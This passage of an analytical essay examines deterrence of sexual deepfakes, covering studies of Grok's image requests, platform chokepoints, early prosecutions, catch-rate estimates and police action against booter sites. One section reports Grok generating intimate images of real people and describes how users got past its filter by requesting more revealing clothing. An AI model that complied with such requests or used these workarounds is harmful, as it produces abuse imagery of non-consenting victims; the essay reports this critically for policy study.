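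Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged possible cases, and one researcher checked each one. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05%, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate image and Grok had produced one. Without the 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture, the figure is 2.94%.

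The 3% found by Fontana and colleagues is not comparable with the 53% that AI Forensics found at the turn of the year. AI Forensics counted every image of a person in minimal clothing, whatever the user had asked for, and its definition would have included consenting adults. Fontana and colleagues counted requests as well as results. They also began collecting data more than a month after X introduced its limits, and say they cannot tell whether abuse had risen or fallen. Their figure is a share of image conversations, so it could stay the same even if the total number of images halved.

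The study shows how some users got past the limits. Few needed to ask outright for a nude. About 60% of the fulfilled requests included making clothes more revealing, and 42% included removing clothes or exposing more skin. Some asked for transparent fabric or a different pose. A filter that looks for explicit words would miss many of these requests. Targets included celebrities and politicians. The researchers' software classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but it put only about half of the people they checked in the right category.

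The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. They made their requests in public, and nearly all of them must have been paying customers, because only subscribers could make images through the account by then. People who feared the police would hardly have done this. Some may have been right not to worry, since many of these edits, such as putting a woman in a swimsuit, may not be crimes where the user lives.

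Nine users accounted for 20% of the cases, and 170 repeat users for 56%. If X had suspended those nine accounts at the outset, the sample would have contained a fifth fewer cases, though the owners could have paid for new accounts. This supports sanctions on accounts more than a general warning, because repeat users had presumably stopped thinking about whether to do it.

Conger and colleagues reported that, after X's limits, people could still make sexual images in private on Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics found far more explicit material there, including full nudity and sexual acts. Some of the millions of requests that disappeared from X may have moved there, but nobody has published counts of images made on the app and website before and after the limits. The fall on X still protected people in one respect, because far fewer fakes appeared publicly in victims' own threads.

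### A law that changed the tool first

X's block varied by country. TechSpot reported that X cited Britain's law against creating sexual deepfakes as its reason for blocking such images there, although that offence was not yet in force in mid-January 2026. In 2024, two deepfake services had similarly responded to a law that the government had only proposed.

British users who tried to make such an image saw the message "Unfortunately I can't generate that kind of image." The law had made these images harder to create, but it had not changed what users knew about the law, because the message did not mention that making the image would soon be a crime. X could easily have added a sentence saying so. The block was also incomplete. According to *The Verge*, whose tests TechSpot described, people in Britain could still use free accounts on X's own apps and website to digitally undress real women.

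Later reports suggest the problem persisted. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI images still on Grok's platform. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January and was still issuing updates in October.

Other AI services acted before the American law took effect. Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, announced policy changes on 23 April 2025, five days before the House vote, and that spring it banned models that reproduce real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites reporting by 404 Media that users had copied more than 5,000 of the models to another site, Hugging Face.

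Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in talk about models and related files on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggest that Civitai's ban may have pushed people there. Their data start on 9 June, after the ban, so the rise cannot be compared with activity before it. A more informative piece of evidence is a July complaint from one user, who wrote that members had been making private replacements for the banned files, but that those for two celebrities were nowhere to be found. The ban had therefore made some fakes harder to make, at least for people who could not train a model themselves.

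### Where obstacles work

Few people who use nudify tools could build one, so they depend on a chain of ordinary companies that host the sites, take the payments, list the apps and show the search results. Ding and colleagues mapped this chain, and the table gives some findings on each part, from their work and others'.

| Company's role | How nudify tools depend on it | What happened when a company acted |
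|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites in one audit | MrDeepfakes closed when a provider withdrew |
| Sign-in | Google's login worked on 53 of the same 85 sites | No measurement |
| Payment | Nudify sites bring in an estimated $36 million a year | Civitai paused card payments in May 2025 and turned to cryptocurrency |
| App stores | Researchers found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's | Both companies removed dozens after press coverage |
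| Search | Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to nudify tools within the first 20 results | No measurement |
| Referral rewards | Users earn credits by recruiting others | Mentions of one leading app collapsed after it changed its terms |

Hosting looks like the strongest point of control because so many sites rely on the same few suppliers. It is also the only one with a clear example of a major site disappearing altogether. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's findings on the other three sites suggest that removing one site does little if others are still open. Withdrawing service from most of the 85 sites at once might work better, since users would have fewer places to go, but no one has tried it.

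Payment firms can shrink the nudify business by cutting off payments to sellers, but this does not stop free sites or hobbyists. Many of the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe are free, and people on 4chan make fakes for strangers without pay.

The app stores' removals do not seem to have solved the problem for long. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, which found apps with 705 million downloads in total. *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard white paper by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, cites another report by the watchdog, published in April 2026, whose searches of the two stores turned up nudify apps with 483 million downloads in total. Neither figure is a count of abuse, because many of these apps also have harmless uses and some people download several.

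The change in referral rewards was a commercial decision. Medeiros and colleagues found that two-thirds of the Reddit posts that mentioned a nudify app contained a referral link, which typically earned its owner free credits. In October 2025, the operator of the most heavily promoted app gave itself the right to cancel credits and end its rewards. Mentions of the app dropped off, and many of those that remained were complaints. Some people switched to rival apps. Even so, referral rewards are an obvious thing for regulators to ban, because people who lose free credits have less reason to recruit their friends.

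These obstacles affect beginners far more than experts. Someone who has downloaded an image model can run it on a home computer without an app store, a payment or a search engine. In the 4chan thread, Medeiros and colleagues classed 17,702 posts as requests for an image and found that only 62 visibly led to one. Their software probably missed some replies, but most people who asked for a fake apparently did not get one in public. To get one, they would need to use a commercial app or learn to make it themselves.

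Other members were willing to give lessons. Medeiros and colleagues could follow only the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 71 moved from other activity to posting images they had made, and 40 of the 71 had previously exchanged posts with somebody who taught. The researchers propose targeting these teachers. The figure suggests that teaching may lead users to make images, but the researchers do not report how many of the users who never made images had also exchanged posts with a teacher. If about half of them had, the teaching may have made no difference.

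Criminal law mostly does not address the companies in the table or the teachers. Ding and colleagues read 63 American state laws on sexual deepfakes and found only five that explicitly covered technology companies. Britain is going further in regulating companies. Its ban on supplying nudify tools already applies, and in September 2026 Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

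The effect of the American removal duties will be hard to measure because, as Harlan and colleagues note, the Act does not require platforms to publish how many intimate images are reported or removed. Harlan and colleagues tested the reporting systems of seven large services between February and May 2026, just before and around the start of the duty. Most services tended to leave a reported image visible while they considered the complaint. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers reported nude images on X. X quickly removed the images reported as breaches of copyright, but three weeks later it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual.

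Fast removal could deter offenders as well as protect victims. Someone who shares a fake to humiliate a former partner gains less if it disappears within two days. But it would not deter someone who makes an image for private use, and 4chan posts vanish within days anyway, often before a victim finds them.

### Why hotline counts do not measure deterrence

Hotlines produce the most widely quoted figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

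The foundation counts what its analysts find, which depends on what the public reports to them, where they look and how much time they have. More analysts or a better search method would raise the total even if offenders made nothing new, so a higher total does not prove that the law failed. If offenders moved into encrypted groups, the total could fall while abuse grew.

If the total includes the videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The fall more likely reflects offenders switching to improved video tools, or analysts finding different collections, than the law deterring people from making stills. The tools were improving so fast that a change in the fear of punishment would be almost impossible to see in such figures.

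A hotline also has no comparison group. These images were illegal in Britain throughout both years, so a change in the law does not explain the increase. The foundation cannot count the images that people decided not to make.

Company reports are also a weak measure of changes in misuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, received more than 30,000 in 2025 about users trying to generate child abuse images with AI. A company that starts checking its users' uploads will send reports where it sent none before, so the total will rise even if misuse does not.

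## Prosecutions and online police campaigns

People thinking of using a nudify tool may see news of court cases, even though they see no police patrols. By autumn 2026, courts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand had passed their first sentences for sexual deepfakes.

### The first sentences

On 8 September 2026, a federal judge in Ohio sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison, the first sentence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, put the 15 years in the headline, and someone who read only that might think posting a deepfake carries a 15-year sentence. The Act's maximums are two years for images of adults and three for images of minors, according to A&E, so most of the sentence must be for Strahler's other crimes.

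The US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes Strahler's crimes. Between December 2024 and June 2025, he sent at least six women real and fake nude images, along with rape threats that mentioned their home addresses. He sent fake nude images of one woman to her co-workers. He also made sexual images using the faces of boys from his community and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. Producing obscene images of children can by itself carry up to 20 years in prison.

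Strahler's case is a poor test of whether the Act deters offenders, because the Act did not exist for the first five months of his campaign. Arrest did not stop him. Local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 and released him, and he went back to harassing the same woman. They charged him again in April, and the FBI arrested him in June after more women came forward. Dominick Gerace, the US Attorney whose office prosecuted him, called the sentence a warning that such conduct brings significant prison time, according to WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026). That warning is believable for stalkers, but someone who has posted one fake of a colleague has little reason to expect a similar sentence.

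The US Department of Justice (2026) announced in May that an Ohio man had received 14 years for using AI to alter images of real minors. *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (US Department of Justice, 2026) reported a five-year term for a Utah man who had such images on his phone. In August, however, a US federal appeals panel ruled that the Constitution protects possessing AI-generated abuse images at home if the images show no real child. People could misread this ruling in the same way as the Supreme Court's 2002 decision.

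The first person prosecuted under Australia's 2024 federal law was William Yeates, who was 18 when he offended and 20 when Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him on 27 October 2026. He used a teenage girl's social media photographs to make sexual images and videos, and posted them with her name and school. Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026) describes him as a law student but does not say when he began his studies. The case shows little more than that legal training does not guarantee restraint. Countryman's *Private school graduate admits deepfake offence* dates the first image he admitted making to 28 October 2024, about eight weeks after the offence came into force, when few first-year law students would have studied it.

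Knowing the law might not have deterred Yeates. He irrationally believed that he and the victim were in a relationship, and after his arrest doctors diagnosed autism and compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. In Robinson and Darley's terms, he may have been unable to apply the rule when he acted.

The prosecutor argued that general deterrence should weigh very heavily and called for "some actual custody". Barnett imposed a sentence of two years and three months but suspended all of it, on condition of three years' good behaviour and a $500 bond. The reasons quoted in The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) concern the harm to the victim, the size of the possible audience, and Yeates's youth, remorse and good prospects, with no mention of deterring other people.

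Knowledge of the law came up most directly in another Australian case. In September 2023, Antonio Rotondo emailed fake nudes of pupils, staff and fashion models to schools and to the organisers of a fashion show. He told police that making them was like having "X-ray vision glasses", according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026). At his sentencing he claimed that his conduct had not been a crime at the time. Australia had no federal deepfake offence in 2023, but a jury had convicted him under older laws on stalking, intimate images and child exploitation material. People who hear that a new law has banned something can easily assume that it was legal before.

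Judge John Allen said Rotondo's lack of remorse and insight meant the court had to consider other means of deterrence, according to InDaily Queensland's *Mum speaks out after deepfake nudes sent to prestigious school* (2026). Earlier financial penalties had not given Rotondo much insight. A court had fined him 25,000 dollars for defying an order to stop publishing the images, and in September 2025 the Federal Court of Australia (2025) ruled against him in a civil case that ended in penalties of 343,500 dollars. McGlynn, an expert witness in the civil case, reports in *Prof McGlynn's Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia* that the court accepted civil penalties can act as a general deterrent.

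| Offender | What he did | Sentence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Strahler, US | Published fakes and real images, stalked and threatened women, made child abuse images | 15 years | Prison |
| Antonio Rotondo, Australia | Emailed fakes of women and girls to schools | 2 years | Had already served it awaiting trial; still in custody on other charges |
| Benjamin Jomaa, Australia | Sent women fakes to extort real nude photographs | More than 2 years | Freed on appeal |
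| William Yeates, Australia | Made and posted fakes of one teenager | 2 years 3 months | No immediate prison |
| Unnamed man aged 21, New Zealand | Made and shared fakes of four young women | 24 months' supervision | No prison |

When Judge Kirralee Perry sentenced Jomaa, she said that "a clear message must be sent to the community" (Farid, *'Sinister, threatening, vulgar': jail for sextortion*). A few weeks later, another judge released him because of his mental health (AAP, *Abhorrent AI sextortionist wins bid to leave prison*). The New Zealand court kept its offender's name secret, and one of his victims questioned this (Higgins, 2026, *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images*). Secrecy protects a young man's chances of rehabilitation, but it removes much of the shame that might deter others.

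A reader who followed all five cases would learn that prison is unlikely without threats, stalking or children's images. That may matter less than the Australian prosecutor supposed, because most research has found that the certainty of being caught deters more reliably than the severity of the punishment. The police identified Yeates, searched his devices and took him to court, which could deter others as much as a jail term would have. But five cases are too few to convince people that the police usually catch offenders.

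### A rough chance of punishment

South Korea's National Police Agency recorded between 156 and 180 deepfake sex crimes a year from 2021 to 2023. In 2024 the police ran a crackdown after an outcry over Telegram channels that traded deepfakes of students, and the total rose to 1,202. They caught 682 suspects that year, of whom 548 were teenagers, including 104 who were under 14 and therefore too young for criminal punishment.

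That leaves 134 adults. In the ten-country survey of 2023, 1.2% of South Korean adults said they had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake video since turning 18, which would be about 530,000 people. If each of them offended in only one year and those years were spread evenly over the previous five, about 106,000 adults offended each year. On those assumptions, the police caught roughly one in 800 adult offenders in 2024. The survey's likely range gives a figure between one in 450 and one in 1,200.

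These assumptions are crude. The survey left out still images, so there were probably more offenders than assumed and a lower chance of being caught. Some people have also offended year after year, which gives the police several chances to catch them. The police also cracked down in 2024 and made far more arrests than in earlier years.

The same calculation isn't possible for teenagers because the surveys covered only adults. Teenagers make up about a tenth of the South Korean population but 80% of the suspects. This may be because they offend more, or because classmates can identify them more easily.

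England and Wales has no comparable total for fakes, but the chance of an offender being charged can be estimated from how often victims go to the police and how often recorded offences lead to a charge. Refuge obtained figures from 24 police forces and found that about 4% of the 13,860 intimate image offences recorded from January 2019 to July 2022 led to a charge. If 4% of victims go to the police, as the Revenge Porn Helpline's figure suggests, about one offender in 600 would be charged. If 51% do, as in the Crest survey, about one in 50 would be.

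This assumes that the police record every report and charge makers of fakes as often as people who share real images. It also applies only if the victim finds out. The charge rate may have risen since 2024, when a new sharing offence removed the need to prove that the offender meant to cause distress. Somebody who makes a fake and shows it to nobody probably has almost no chance of being charged.

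In the United States, the gap between offending and punishment looks even larger. Almost 11 months after the Act took effect, prosecutors announced Strahler's guilty plea, which they believed was the first conviction under it. The three-country survey found that 2.6% of American adults, or about seven million people, had made, shared or threatened to share an AI fake. If only one in a hundred of them published a fake in the Act's first year, that would be about 70,000 people. The true chance of punishment must be higher than one in 70,000, because federal cases take time and states prosecute too, but it could be many times higher and still be tiny.

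All these estimates are below the one in 30 risk needed to deter the person in the worked example once they know that the act is a crime. Deterrence here therefore depends on people overestimating the risk.

### Police action against paid cyberattacks

The closest precedent with measured results comes from another cheap form of online misuse, the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or a person's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called "booters" sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. Professional Security reported that many buyers were gamers who wanted revenge on another player, and that the largest booter was carrying out between 30,000 and 50,000 attacks a day. The sites often call themselves "stress testers", so a teenager could mistake them for a legal service. Like a nudify site, a booter lets a customer with no technical skill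 harm someone from home.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured what happened to these attacks after police and others intervened. In a common form of attack, the attacker sends requests to ordinary servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. The researchers ran dozens of decoy servers that looked useful for this purpose. Each time an attacker tried to use one, they recorded an attack and its target. They used five years of these records, along with the totals that booters publish about themselves.

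They then modelled the weekly number of attacks, allowing for the general trend and the time of year, and tested whether the number fell below its expected level after each intervention. Widely publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, while the effects of broader action lasted longer.

| Action | Date | Measured effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
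|---|---|---|---|
| The Hack Forums website closed its booter market | October 2016 | Fell worldwide | 13 weeks |
| UK National Crime Agency search adverts | December 2017 to June 2018 | Stopped growing in the UK while growing in the US | About six months |
| FBI seized 15 sites, alongside arrests | December 2018 | Fell by about a third | At least 10 weeks |
| International police seized about 48 sites | December 2022 | Fell by 20–40% | At most about six weeks |
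| International police seized 13 more | May 2023 | Little or no effect | – |

The adverts are the most relevant to legal awareness because they explained that booter attacks were illegal. The National Crime Agency paid Google to show them to young men in Britain who searched for booters. Rao and Thakur consider this kind of search warning for intimate images. Attacks on British targets levelled off while the campaign ran.

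Britain was a single case, though, and the agency did not choose at random who saw the adverts. American attacks may have grown for reasons that did not apply in Britain. The study counted attacks by the target's location, so an attack by a British teenager on an American opponent counted towards the American total. Police also closed Webstresser, a major booter, in April 2018, in the middle of the campaign. Because the adverts came from a police agency, they could have made viewers think they were more likely to be caught, as well as teaching them the law.

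Seizing sites had a less lasting effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the FBI operation of December 2018 using records from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. One seized booter returned three days later at an address its operators had registered in June, and old customers could log in with the same accounts. The operation reduced the traffic that booters sent to the servers they exploit, but had no significant effect on the traffic that reached victims. Collier and colleagues found a one-third fall, but they counted attacks, while *DDoS Hide & Seek* measured the volume of traffic, which a few large attacks can keep up.

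The later seizures better show what repeated enforcement can do. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) studied the two waves of December 2022 and May 2023, using website traffic, records of millions of attacks, and conversations on forums and Telegram. About half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second returned, typically within two days. The replacement sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals, but total attacks soon recovered, presumably because customers found other sellers.

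The seizures did have some effect on people's beliefs. Forum users grew more worried about their safety, and some operators left the business. The National Crime Agency also ran fake booter sites to catch customers, and its officers replied on Hack Forums to people who asked for attack tools. These tactics work without many arrests, and they probably raised the perceived chance of punishment, since any seller might now be the police. According to the study, one practical limit is that search engines may not welcome adverts for deceptive sites, even when the police run them.

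Punishment remained rare. Webstresser had more than 138,000 registered users, and in January 2019 Europol said that more than 250 customers of Webstresser and other booters would face action. That is fewer than one for every 500 registered Webstresser users, although some people must have held several accounts. In December 2024, police seized 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action.

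These results give little reason to expect that the Strahler and Yeates sentences alone will do much to reduce sexual deepfakes. They also suggest that seizing nudify sites would reduce the abuse for a few weeks. Kolina Koltai, who investigates such sites, told Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that their owners often buy several web addresses in advance, as the booter's operators did, and that other services replace any site that closes.

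Search adverts look more promising. They cost little and reach people who are about to offend, and the police could repeat the British campaign almost unchanged for nudify searches. Its effect would be harder to measure, because decoy servers cannot count fake nudes. A police force could run the adverts in some regions but not others and compare how many visits nudify sites get from each. The same approach would suit AI-assisted hacking by beginners who buy a ready-made service.

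### A thousand young Danes

In January 2018, Danish police announced charges of distributing child pornography against more than 1,000 young people for sharing a sexual video of two 15-year-olds, mostly through Facebook Messenger. Facebook had reported the files to the American authorities, who passed the information to Denmark through Europol. News reports at the time said those convicted could expect a short suspended sentence and about ten years on a register that would bar them from many jobs with children.

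The case comes as close as any to certain punishment for sharing an image, because Facebook's records could identify everyone who had passed the video on, even if no victim or classmate came forward. It also led to charges against a thousand people at once and made headlines around the world, so it should be as likely as any enforcement action to teach a generation the rule.

There seems to be no survey of young Danes that used the same questions before and after the charges, so nobody knows how much their knowledge or behaviour changed. A simple survey in Denmark and Sweden in 2017 and 2018 would have helped. Friends of those charged probably learned the rule, as the co-defendants did in Philippe's French study, but this is a guess. Because the video was real, some young people may have concluded that the law does not cover fakes.

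A similar operation against deepfakes would depend on the platform. A company that scans messages can find a known image wherever someone forwards it. An encrypted app cannot easily do this, and scanning for known images would miss a new fake.

### What it costs to prosecute teenagers

Stricter enforcement would fall mostly on young people. In South Korea, four in five of the suspects in 2024 were teenagers, and almost everyone affected in the Danish case was also young. A conviction at 16 can affect someone's job applications for years, even after they have matured.

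English law allows more leniency than Denmark's did. A person under 18 who makes an indecent image of a child goes on the sex offenders' register only if a court sentences them to at least 12 months in custody. Since 2016, police have also been able to record such an offence by a child and take no further action if they decide it would not be in the public interest. That record can still appear in a detailed background check for some jobs if a senior officer considers it relevant.

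The numbers get worse if the aim is to make punishment likely enough to deter. Suppose 30 pupils in a school of 1,000 make a fake nude in a year. Tyler's review suggests that deterrence requires a 30% risk, so the authorities would have to catch nine of the 30. Prosecuting that many every year would give dozens of pupils from each school a criminal record within a few years, for an offence that most of them would probably have stopped committing anyway.

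If the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, a suspension, a call to parents or a visit from a police officer could deter nearly as well as a court case, as long as it happens nearly every time. Courts could then concentrate on people like Strahler and Jomaa, who threaten or extort their victims. However, schools would handle most cases quietly, so pupils who weren't involved would never hear of them. A head teacher can partly solve this by telling the whole school that staff dealt with several cases last term, without naming anyone.

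Publicizing rare convictions widely may also lower the perceived chance of punishment, even as it raises awareness that the act is a crime. Gerace's office described Strahler as the first person in the nation convicted under the Act. That made the case newsworthy, but readers could also infer that the government had convicted nobody else in almost 11 months. Readers of the reports about Yeates could draw the same conclusion about a law that was two years old.

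The National Crime Agency's adverts avoided this problem by saying that the attacks were illegal without mentioning how many people the police had caught. A police force that wants to publicise its results could report frequent actions, such as warnings, home visits and phone seizures, instead of waiting for a rare prison sentence. That would work only if the numbers were large enough to impress a seventeen-year-old who knows several people who have offended and gone unpunished.
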